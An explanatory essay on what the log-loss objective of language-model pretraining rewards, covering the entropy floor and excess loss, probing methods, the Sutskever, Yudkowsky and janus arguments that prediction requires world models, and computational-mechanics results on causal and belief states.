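# What an ideal predictor of text would have to compute, and what that shows about trained language models

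## What does a language model's training reward?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which compute their results using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these parameters by training the network to predict the next piece of existing text, over trillions of words. Some researchers argue that doing this very well would require modelling the world that the text describes and the people who wrote it, so the training pushes a network towards rich cognition. Others regard the networks as superficial mimics of their training data. Part of the dispute is about what the training rewards, and the mathematics of that part is short and uncontroversial.

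### Tokens, contexts and the log loss

The network reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used several small open models. One of them, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 entries. Across the models and English texts in the paper, the average token length ranged from about 3.6 to 4.8 characters.

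Given the text before a token, called the context, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then applies a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a token given probability 1, 1 bit for 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1024. The log loss is also called cross-entropy, negative log-likelihood, or code length, the last because a good code uses exactly that many bits for a token of that probability.

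During training, the network predicts each token from the real preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand separate predictions. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over these predictions. The loss does not measure whether the text is true or useful, or how the network arrived at its probabilities.

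### The entropy floor and the excess loss

Writers have real choices about how to go on, so even a perfect forecaster would pay something. To say how much, theorists assume that the training text comes from a probability distribution. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the accounting for a single prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next in some context, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. Since $x$ turns up with frequency $p(x)$, the expected loss is the sum of $p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)}$ over all tokens, and this splits into two parts:

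$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)} \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The part with $\log\frac{1}{p(x)}$ is the entropy of the next token, which measures how uncertain that token is and does not depend on the model. The part with $\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number $t$ is at most $t-1$, so the sum of $p\ln\frac{q}{p}$ is at most the sum of $p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)$, which is at most zero because the probabilities $q$ add up to no more than one. Flipping the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, with equality only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every token.

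Averaged over all contexts, a model's log loss equals the entropy of the next token plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The first term is the entropy floor, and the second is the excess loss. The ideal predictor gives the true probabilities in every context, so its excess loss is zero and no predictor can have a lower average loss.

Suppose that only two tokens can follow some context, and they are equally likely. The lowest possible average loss is then 1 bit. A model that assigns them probabilities of 75% and 25% has a loss of 0.415 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, for an average of about 1.21 bits.

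| Model's probabilities (truth 50/50) | Expected loss | Floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| 60/40 | 1.03 bits | 1 bit | 0.03 |
| 75/25 | 1.21 bits | 1 bit | 0.21 |
| 99/1 | 3.33 bits | 1 bit | 2.33 |

The log loss penalizes mild errors lightly and overconfidence heavily. On average, it is lowest when the forecast gives the true probabilities, so it rewards a model for matching the frequencies of the text, including those of its spelling mistakes and false statements.

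We can't tell from the loss alone how much of it is excess. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of that choice is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess. The model in the table's top row also has a loss of 1 bit, but none of it is excess. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know how uncertain the choice really was, and a corpus alone doesn't provide that information.

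Every model's average loss is at or above the floor, so the lowest loss any model has reached is an upper bound on the floor. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the best of a group of models to get a bound of about 0.71 bits per byte, a byte being roughly one character of English. Another method is to fit a curve to the losses of models of increasing size and extrapolate. Arora and Goyal take the published fit for Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, and treat its constant term, 1.61 in natural-logarithm units per token, as the floor. By the same formula, a model with a hundred billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would have a loss of about 1.86, of which only about 0.25 would be excess. This interpretation assumes that unlimited growth in both parameters and data would reduce the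 excess to zero, which a curve fitted to finite models cannot establish.

An ideal predictor's average loss equals the average entropy of its own forecasts. Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement between the two at long contexts for three of their four models, while the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, was systematically more confident than its losses justified. But they point out that a model can show this agreement without being near-perfect. For example, if a text strictly alternates between two tokens and a model always gives each a 50% chance, its forecast entropy and its loss are both 1 bit per token, even though the lowest achievable average loss is zero.

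The floor also depends on how much context the predictor sees, since extra text can never make the next token less predictable on average. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss of the models they tested was still falling slowly on web text at contexts of about ten thousand characters, but seemed to level off on poetry. A model's loss could in principle keep falling with longer context even if the floor did not, so they also counted pairs of characters directly, without a model, and found small but significant correlations across thousands of characters. Text early in a document therefore helps predict text much later, and a predictor that ignores it has a higher loss.

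### The objective, the ideal predictor and the trained model

Debates about language models often confuse three mathematically distinct things. The objective is the scoring rule, average log loss on a body of text. The ideal predictor is a mathematical function that achieves the lowest possible average log loss, and nobody has built it. The trained model is a finite network produced by one training run with limited data and computing time, and its loss is higher than the ideal predictor's.

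Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that predicting the next token is all the model does. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask the reader to compare a system for questions about baseball with one for baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so that can't explain why the baseball system is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. Explaining the difference requires looking at what each network has learned.

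Even if a perfect predictor must distinguish certain situations in the world, current models may not distinguish them. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a theorem about which situations a model has to keep apart to reach the lowest possible loss, but presents it as a result about the target of the objective, with no guarantee that realistic training gets there. Conversely, a trained model that misreads the councilmen sentence has some excess loss, so its mistake is no evidence that the objective fails to reward working out who feared violence.

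All of this concerns training on existing text. Developers train most deployed models further, by fine-tuning them on example answers and by reinforcement learning from human ratings or checkable results, and this later training has its own objectives.

### Latent states and world models

A latent state is a fact about the process that produced the text but that the text does not state outright, such as whether a reviewer liked the product or where the pieces stand after a list of chess moves. Dalla Riva makes this precise by letting each state of the world determine a probability for every next token in every context. No amount of text could teach a model to distinguish two states that give identical probabilities in all contexts. If the probabilities differ, a predictor that treats the states alike has a higher loss than one that knows which state holds. A real predictor sees only the text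 so far, so the most it can have is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the latent states.

The term "world model" has been used more loosely. Here it means internal states that correspond to the states and transitions of some domain and that the model uses to make its predictions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, take these two conditions from the philosophy of mind and call them structural isomorphism and exploitation.

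Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates structural correspondences with the place cells of the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in one particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite one another strongly, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the terrain. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain also runs through this network to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the brain exploits the correspondence.

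Mirroring a structure is not enough to show that a network represents it. An observer can match a network to almost any structure, given enough internal states and the freedom to choose afterwards which state stands for what. Williams adds a worry about systems trained only on text. A network's states might match a real-world structure only because patterns of word use match it too. Those patterns, rather than the real-world structure, would then explain the network's success.

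Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also require that a function as simple as the one that reads the state from the network's internal representations should fail when applied directly to the input. If it succeeds, the data already contained the model and the network did not have to compute it. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already roughly capture relations such as country and capital, so finding those relations inside a network does not by itself show that the network computed them. The paper's standard is weaker than the definition above in that it covers only the current state of the domain and leaves transitions to later work.

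### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such states with probes. They run a network on texts for which they know some property, such as whether a review is favourable, and record the activations, the numbers that pass through one of the network's layers. They then train a small separate classifier to predict the property from the activations, and test it on new texts. They usually use a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful probe might compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the activations.

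Even simple probes need controls, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One is to run the same probe on a network with random parameters, where it can do surprisingly well. Another, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to scramble the labels. A probe that still scores well has memorised its training examples and reveals little about the network.

A probe that passes these tests shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations fall into two blocks, where one block contains a perfect map of the domain and all later layers take input only from the other. The probe would succeed even though the map had no influence on any prediction. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a certain linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the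 task, yet probes could still learn to recover it. An unsuccessful probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025).

To establish that a network uses information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations while the network is running and check whether its predictions change as the hypothesis implies. The classic case, which Li and colleagues retell, is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit's activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although nobody had given the network that label. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held the unit at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one. This shows that the unit can steer the output, though later work has questioned how much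 it matters to ordinary prediction.

Experiments that edit a model's activations have given mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes find. Belinkov reports that Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at sentences designed to test agreement, and its performance on general text barely changed. Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting whatever the probes relied on. Properties that probes had recovered easily often turned out to matter little to word prediction. The two teams drew opposite conclusions about probes in general, but they tested different properties in different ways, so it is safer to infer that researchers have to check case by case whether a model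 uses a property. Even when an edit has no effect, the model may still use the property. Li and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, may write the same state at several layers, so a later layer can restore what the researcher changed.

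## Why think that predicting text requires modelling the world and its authors?

Researchers usually expect to find latent states in a network's activations because of an argument about prediction. Text has causes, including the events it describes and the thoughts of its writer, and a predictor that works out those causes can make better guesses about the next token. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when ChatGPT appeared, became the best-known advocate of this argument through interviews he gave in 2022 and 2023. Parts of the argument are much older than language models.

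### Guessing letters and compressing text

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), wanted to know how predictable English is. He could count only short letter sequences, because he had no frequency tables for sequences longer than three letters. But he reasoned that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. He therefore asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the correct letter after every mistake. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly, and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables.

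The passage began with a dim room and went on to "a small oblong reading lamp". The subject guessed the first three letters of "reading" wrong, then every remaining letter of "reading lamp" right. The subject may have used knowledge of what small oblong objects people keep in dim rooms, or may just have recognized a familiar phrase, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Shannon mentioned only familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar.

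Guesses improved with more context. In a further test with a hundred samples of text, the first guess was right 47 times when the subject knew the three preceding letters and 80 times when the subject knew a hundred. Shannon estimated from such results that the entropy of ordinary literary English falls to roughly one bit per letter when the predictor can see up to 100 preceding letters.

He also noticed that prediction can shorten a text. If we replace every letter the subject guessed correctly with a dash and keep only the letters the subject missed, an identical twin who would make the same guesses could rebuild the whole passage. Two copies of one prediction program can replace the subject and the twin, so a good predictor of text can also be used to compress it.

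In 1999 Matt Mahoney drew on this connection to propose measuring progress in artificial intelligence by how well programs compress text, and in 2006 Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. They reasoned that a program needs knowledge of language and the world to predict what people write, so a smaller compressed file is evidence of more knowledge. Like the log loss, though, a compression score doesn't show how the program makes its predictions.

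Sutskever had a similar idea when he helped to start OpenAI. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an edited transcript of his conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, he recalls that learning through compression was one of the company's two big initial ideas, when nobody knew how to make networks learn well from unlabelled data. His intuition was that a network can't compress data really well without extracting "all the hidden secrets which exist in it". He saw the unit that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews as early confirmation.

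### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever used the example of a mystery novel to explain the link between prediction and understanding to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2022, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*). On the last page, the detective is about to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is the culprit's name.

A predictor that has learned only the habits of English can predict that a name comes next and favour the names of the book's characters. To do better, it has to combine clues scattered over hundreds of pages, as an attentive reader would. Sutskever thought that a really good system might narrow the choice to two or three names, which he said would suggest that it had understood something very significant about the novel. He added that "understanding" is nebulous, but that it is easy to measure whether a network guesses the next word correctly. Researchers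 can therefore work on improving the predictions without first settling what understanding is.

The example involves the author's mind as well as the events of the story. One reader might work out who had the key to the library, while another might reason that mystery writers seldom make the obvious suspect guilty, which is a belief about writers rather than about this murder. Either inference would lower the loss. But a network could also get the name right because its training text included a plot summary of the novel. The example therefore tests understanding only if the training text did not reveal the ending, and even then it tests the prediction of just one word in a very long book.

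In 2022 Sutskever argued that *if* a network predicted such words really well, it would have to understand the novel. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he made a claim about existing networks. He told Huang in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* that a large network that learns to predict the next word accurately learns a world model. He called text "a projection of the world" and said the network learns a compressed representation of the process that produced it, including people's hopes, dreams and motivations. He also said this representation becomes more detailed as the network's predictions become more accurate, so he took GPT-4's better next-word prediction as a gain in understanding.

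In another 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why a network that learns to predict what people write should surpass people rather than just match them. Sutskever replied that predicting text well requires understanding "the underlying reality" behind it. He thought a network could deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce people's behaviour from next-token prediction. A network that knew how people's characteristics shape their behaviour could then, he said, estimate what a person with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. He expected this extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

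### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem of controlling advanced AI, also denies that human ability is the limit, but for a different reason. Sutskever relied on what a trained network could extrapolate, while *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) looks at what the training task demands. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He argues that the difficulty doesn't stop at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

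Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads 8633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them. A predictor reads the product first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest. There are 21 two-digit primes, and a predictor that gives each an equal chance has a loss of about 4.4 bits on the first factor. If the list always puts the smaller prime first, a predictor that can factor has almost no loss. For primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't succeed at this for primes of any significant size. He uses the example only to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the process it predicts.

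Yudkowsky's next example uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a short string of characters from which nobody can practically recover the original. Suppose a page lists each hash followed by the original text. The person who made the page only had to run the function forwards, but a predictor would have to run it backwards. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. A GAN could produce a perfectly realistic pair by making up its own text, computing the hash and printing the hash first. Making up a realistic pair wouldn't reduce a predictor's loss, which depends on the probability it gave to the text that the page actually contains.

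Such lists are rare, but Yudkowsky finds the same asymmetry in ordinary documents. Scientists run an experiment and write down the results, but a predictor has to work out the results without running the experiment. Journalists report events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. People make mistakes without trying to, but to predict a mistake, the predictor has to work out how that particular person tends to go wrong. Writers can spend hours or days on a text, but the network has to predict each token in the limited number of steps that its layers allow.

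In Yudkowsky's simplest example, somebody asks you to make up random words and you reply, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Producing the last word takes no skill, since any other noise would have done as well. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps also reads your entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor that gave the word a one-in-a-million chance. Such a mind could also imitate you convincingly, but it would not be limited to your level of intelligence. Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that GPTs have reached this level.

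The example assumes that your history helps predict which noise you will make. If the choice really is random, or depends on things that leave no trace in the text, even the ideal predictor has a high loss on it, and extra intelligence doesn't help. How much of the apparent randomness in human text is of this kind is an empirical question that the example doesn't settle.

Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, a phrase that several readers disputed in the comments. He also thinks it would be surprising if networks solved such a different task by thinking the way humans do. Another reader pointed out that the post argues that the training task is prediction, but its title makes a claim about what the trained networks are. That criticism seems right, and it applies to much of the wider debate.

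### Simulators

In his last line, Yudkowsky denies that GPTs are imitators or "simulators". The second term comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. As Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had imagined agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that GPT was none of these. GPT carries a text forward according to the rules and genres of language, much as physics carries a situation forward according to physical laws. If the text calls for Darth Vader, the network produces Vader's lines without necessarily having Vader's aims. Janus relays a story in which a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On janus's account,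 the model was completing a different kind of text each time.

Janus had a mathematical reason to expect simulations to become rich. The log loss is lowest for the rule that generated the text, so training pushes the network's rule towards that one. If the loss on unseen text kept falling, janus reasoned, the network would have to be learning every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. Janus left open whether current methods can get that far. They might not, because some of the necessary predictions may be too difficult to learn, and text may contain too little information to make them possible. A page or two of text is compatible with many different real situations.

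Yudkowsky and janus disagree about which part of predicting text is hard. Yudkowsky guesses that inferring exactly who is speaking is harder than speaking as them. He rejects the idea that a network mainly needs the ability to be any person, plus some less intelligent process that works out which person to be. He compares the network to someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like flint. Both accounts require the network to infer facts about the speaker that the text doesn't state, so both suggest that prediction requires a model of authors.

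### The argument in 2026

People still make this argument, now about far more capable systems. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case histories of patients with a new disease that they don't understand. One patient, a bat farmer, arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctor can write "fever" after seeing it happen, but a network has to predict the word from the first half of the sentence. It can make a plausible guess because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. To keep improving on such cases, though, it would need something like a theory of the disease.

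According to the post, a network that keeps getting better at predicting text eventually encodes a world model, and there is no clear ceiling on how smart it could get. The post compares old and new models on how many faces each half has when you cut a cube in two. An old Llama model from Meta answered three, while modern models correctly answer six, since each half is a box. This is weak evidence about prediction in particular, because developers also train modern models by reinforcement learning and have made many other changes since the old Llama.

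Alexander defends a similar view in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten. He separates the process that shaped a system from what the system does when it runs. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding theory, the brain, like a language model, learns by predicting its next input, and this produces an internal model of the world that people use for other things. He thinks a language model's internals probably look like a world model too.

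Alexander cites an experiment from Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as points along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is strong evidence that the network does more than look up which tokens tend to follow which. It is much weaker evidence that the network models the world, since the length of a line is a fact about the page and not about what the text describes, such as the doctors' patients or the detective's suspects.

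### The argument in numbered steps

The proponents state the argument in different ways, but most versions fit the following outline.

1. What people write depends on causes outside the text, such as events in the world and the writer's knowledge, aims and feelings.
2. These causes affect which token comes next, even where the text has not stated them outright.
3. If the preceding text gives evidence about the causes, a predictor that uses this evidence correctly has a lower average loss than one that ignores it.
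4. Some causes are harder to infer from the text than it was for the writer to produce the text.
5. When developers train a large network on enough text, the network lowers its loss by coming to model the causes.

Steps 1 to 3 support the incentive claim, that modelling the causes of text better makes a lower loss possible, provided those causes affect some prediction. Dalla Riva's analysis of states with identical token probabilities shows why the condition is needed. Taken to the limit, the same steps give the ideal-predictor claim, that a perfect predictor must take account of the causes of text. Adding step 4 gives the no-ceiling claim, that the objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish the trained-model claim, that existing networks model these causes, which depends on step 5.

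| Claim | Who asserts it |
|---|---|
| Incentive claim | Yudkowsky, Sutskever and janus, each in their own terms |
| Ideal-predictor claim | Janus, about the limit of falling loss; Sutskever, in the conditional form he gave Greenberg; implicit in Yudkowsky |
| No-ceiling claim | Yudkowsky, from tasks that are harder to predict than to write; Sutskever, from extrapolation to imaginary people, in his 2023 interview with Patel; AGI Friday |
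| Trained-model claim | Sutskever, from March 2023; AGI Friday; Astral Codex Ten, with a "probably" |

Shannon made none of these claims. He defined an ideal predictor by the probabilities of the next letter and took no position on what a machine would need to know to compute them. Janus comes close to the claim about trained models in places, and suggests that training on varied text seems to make networks learn general rules behind it. Yudkowsky makes no such claim about world models, and he notes that GPT-4 is still not as smart as a human in many ways.

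### The step from the ideal predictor to the trained model

Step 5 is the disputed step. The mathematics of the log loss does not support it, because a network can lower its loss in many ways. It can memorise passages, learn which phrases go together, or pick up the conventions of a genre, and these may account for most of the improvement in a given training run. The remaining improvement might require working out who committed the murder, and the network might never learn to do that, either because it is too small or because training fails to find the right parameters.

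Sutskever links prediction to understanding through compression, arguing that a network that predicts *really well* can't have done so by shallow means. The strength of this argument depends on how close the network's loss is to the entropy floor and on which predictions make up the excess, and neither can be determined from the average loss. His claim that more accuracy means more understanding also assumes that the gains include predictions that require understanding. A network could lower its average loss by getting better at boilerplate without improving its guesses about the culprit in a detective novel.

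In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader held that the lowest possible value of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach, which depends more on the system's architecture and limits. Another agreed but thought this irrelevant, because they read Yudkowsky as arguing only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Both can be right, because they were addressing different claims. The limits of a particular system bear on the trained-model claim, but not on the incentive and no-ceiling claims.

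Sutskever later told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called a very fundamental problem. One of his examples was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that AI systems make. He attributed some of the gap between models' test scores and their practical usefulness to reinforcement learning, which companies may design with the tests in mind.

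Sutskever did not withdraw the claim that networks learn something about the process behind the text. He still described the data for next-token training as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and said that the training is an attempt to capture it. But he found it hard to understand how a model relies on this data, and he suggested that some mistakes might occur because the data happens to support one thing less well than another.

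Sutskever's remarks about the models of late 2025 bear most directly on his own earlier argument about surpassing people. In 2023 he had expected a network to learn how thoughts and feelings produce behaviour, and then to extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its data. That requires the kind of generalisation he now found lacking. He was also less sure what text can teach about feelings. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever said it was not obvious whether a network could learn from text alone whatever the man had lost.

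## What would a perfect predictor of text have to know?

Computational mechanics specifies exactly what a perfect predictor has to keep track of, regardless of what today's networks have learned. Physicists began to develop this theory in the late 1980s to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It supports a more modest version of the ideal-predictor claim than Sutskever's, which involves understanding the reality behind the text.

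### Causal states

The past, at any point in a text, is everything written so far. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two pasts in the same causal state if every possible continuation, however long, has the same probability after one as after the other. Two such pasts may look nothing alike, but a predictor that knows the causal state can't predict any better by knowing more about the past.

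We can find the causal states in stages. First we group all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token. Then we split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups that remain when looking further ahead would not split any of them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the whole past, and that no other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well takes less memory. They measure memory by the entropy of the groups, which is the average number of bits needed to record which group the current past is in. They also show that no other grouping predicts as well with as little memory, apart from groupings that differ only on pasts with probability zero.

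The proof that a perfect predictor must distinguish between all the causal states relies on a fact about entropy. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than its parts do on average. If a predictor's memory doesn't distinguish between two pasts with different futures, it can only predict a mixture of those futures, so at some point its loss will be higher than that of a predictor that remembers which past occurred. A perfect predictor can make finer distinctions than the causal states, but these use more memory without improving its predictions.

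We could therefore always work out the current causal state from a perfect predictor's memory. This is the exact sense in which such a predictor has to "know" something. Even a machine that simply stored the whole text so far would satisfy the condition, because the text determines its causal state. The theorem limits what a perfect predictor can forget, but it doesn't imply that the machine holds the causal state in any convenient form. Machines with very different workings can make the same forecasts.

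The word "causal" also suggests a stronger claim than the theory makes. Shalizi and Crutchfield use what they call the weakest notion of causation that mathematics allows, in which one kind of event follows another with a fixed probability. A causal state is a class of texts, not an event in the world. In Sutskever's detective novel, a perfect predictor has to distinguish two sets of clues if they make different continuations likely, for example because one makes the butler's arrest more probable. Detective novels name the culprit, so this comes close to requiring the predictor to work out who did it. But a fact about the murder that could never affect the remaining pages does not change the causal state.

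The theorems also rest on assumptions that only partly fit text. Tokens are discrete and come one at a time, as the theory requires. But the theory also assumes that the past is infinite and that the source is stationary, meaning that the probabilities don't depend on the position in the sequence. Real documents have beginnings, and writing changes over the decades.

### A source we can work out by hand

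Causal states are defined from the text alone, but we can also start from the process that generates the text. A hidden Markov model is a simple example of such a process. It is in one of several states that the reader can't see, and at each step it produces a token and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities. A reader who knows how the model works but not which state it is in can hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

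Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating this belief. Let $\eta_i$ be the current probability that the source is in state $i$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ writes token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the reader sees $x$, the new probability of state $j$ is

$$\eta'_j \;=\; \frac{\sum_i \eta_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_k \eta_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

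The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the source could have written $x$ and ended in state $j$. The denominator is the probability the reader gave to $x$ beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. The reader applies this formula, which is Bayes' rule, once per token.

Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with the Zero-One-Random process, which writes a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three hidden states, called Zero, One and Random here after what the source is about to write. A reader who joins at an unknown point starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3.

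Suppose the reader now sees a 1. The source can't have been in Zero. One had probability 1/3 and always writes a 1, so the weight for having been in One and now being in Random is 1/3. Random also had probability 1/3 but writes a 1 only half the time, so the weight for having been in Random and now being in Zero is 1/6. After rescaling, the reader gives 2/3 to Random and 1/3 to Zero. If the next token is 0, the move from Random to Zero has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the move from Zero to One also has weight 1/3. After "10", the reader therefore gives 1/2 to Zero and 1/2 to One.

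The reader learns more if the two tokens come in the other order, 0 then 1. After the 0, the reader's belief is 2/3 in One and 1/3 in Zero. A source in Zero can't write a 1, so when a 1 follows, the source must have been in One and must now be in Random. The same steps give the belief after every text of up to two tokens.

| Text so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
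| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast for the next token is 50/50 before any text, after "01" and after "10", but the three beliefs are different and lead to different forecasts for the token after next. That token has a 50% chance of being 0 before any text, a 100% chance after "01" and a 25% chance after "10".

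A predictor that remembered only its forecast for the next token could not tell whether it had read "01" or "10", which are equally common. This does not raise its loss on the next token, which is a coin flip either way. On the token after that, its average loss is about 0.91 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for a predictor that remembers. An objective that scores only the next token therefore also rewards keeping information about distant tokens, because each of them eventually becomes the next token.

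The reader always knows the state for certain after three tokens. From then on, the average loss is 1/3 of a bit per token, because one token in three is random. Before that, the ideal predictor has an extra loss of 0.67 bits on the first token, 0.58 on the second and 0.33 on the third. These add up to 1.58 bits, or $\log_2 3$, which is the initial uncertainty about the three states. Even a predictor that knows how the source works has this extra loss, because it still has to infer which state the source is in. Shai and colleagues therefore distinguish learning how a source works, which a network does in training, from inferring its current state, which it has to do afresh for each text.

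### Why predicting can take more memory than writing

Yudkowsky's list of multiplied primes showed that prediction can take more computation than writing, and it can also take more memory. The author of a detective novel can choose the culprit at the start and then has to remember only one name, while a perfect predictor has to keep a probability for every suspect and update them all with each clue.

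The Zero-One-Random table has seven belief states for a source with three hidden states, although four of them occur only in the first few tokens. Shai and colleagues also use a source called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which generates two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Five hidden states are enough to generate this sequence. Someone who starts reading in the middle needs 36 belief states, because they have to work out which bits are random and which one the others determine, even though no single bit gives any information about any other single bit.

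For a third source, called Mess3, a perfect predictor has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs about the hidden state. Mess3 has three hidden states and writes the tokens A, B and C, but any state can write any token, so a reader never becomes certain of the state. We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves all the points in the triangle into a smaller region, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs that a reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. A perfect predictor has to track its position in this pattern, even though the source itself is always in one of only three states.

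Belief states depend on which source we assume, and many sources can produce the same text. Causal states avoid this problem by grouping together beliefs that give the same probability to every continuation. A perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish between beliefs in the same causal state.

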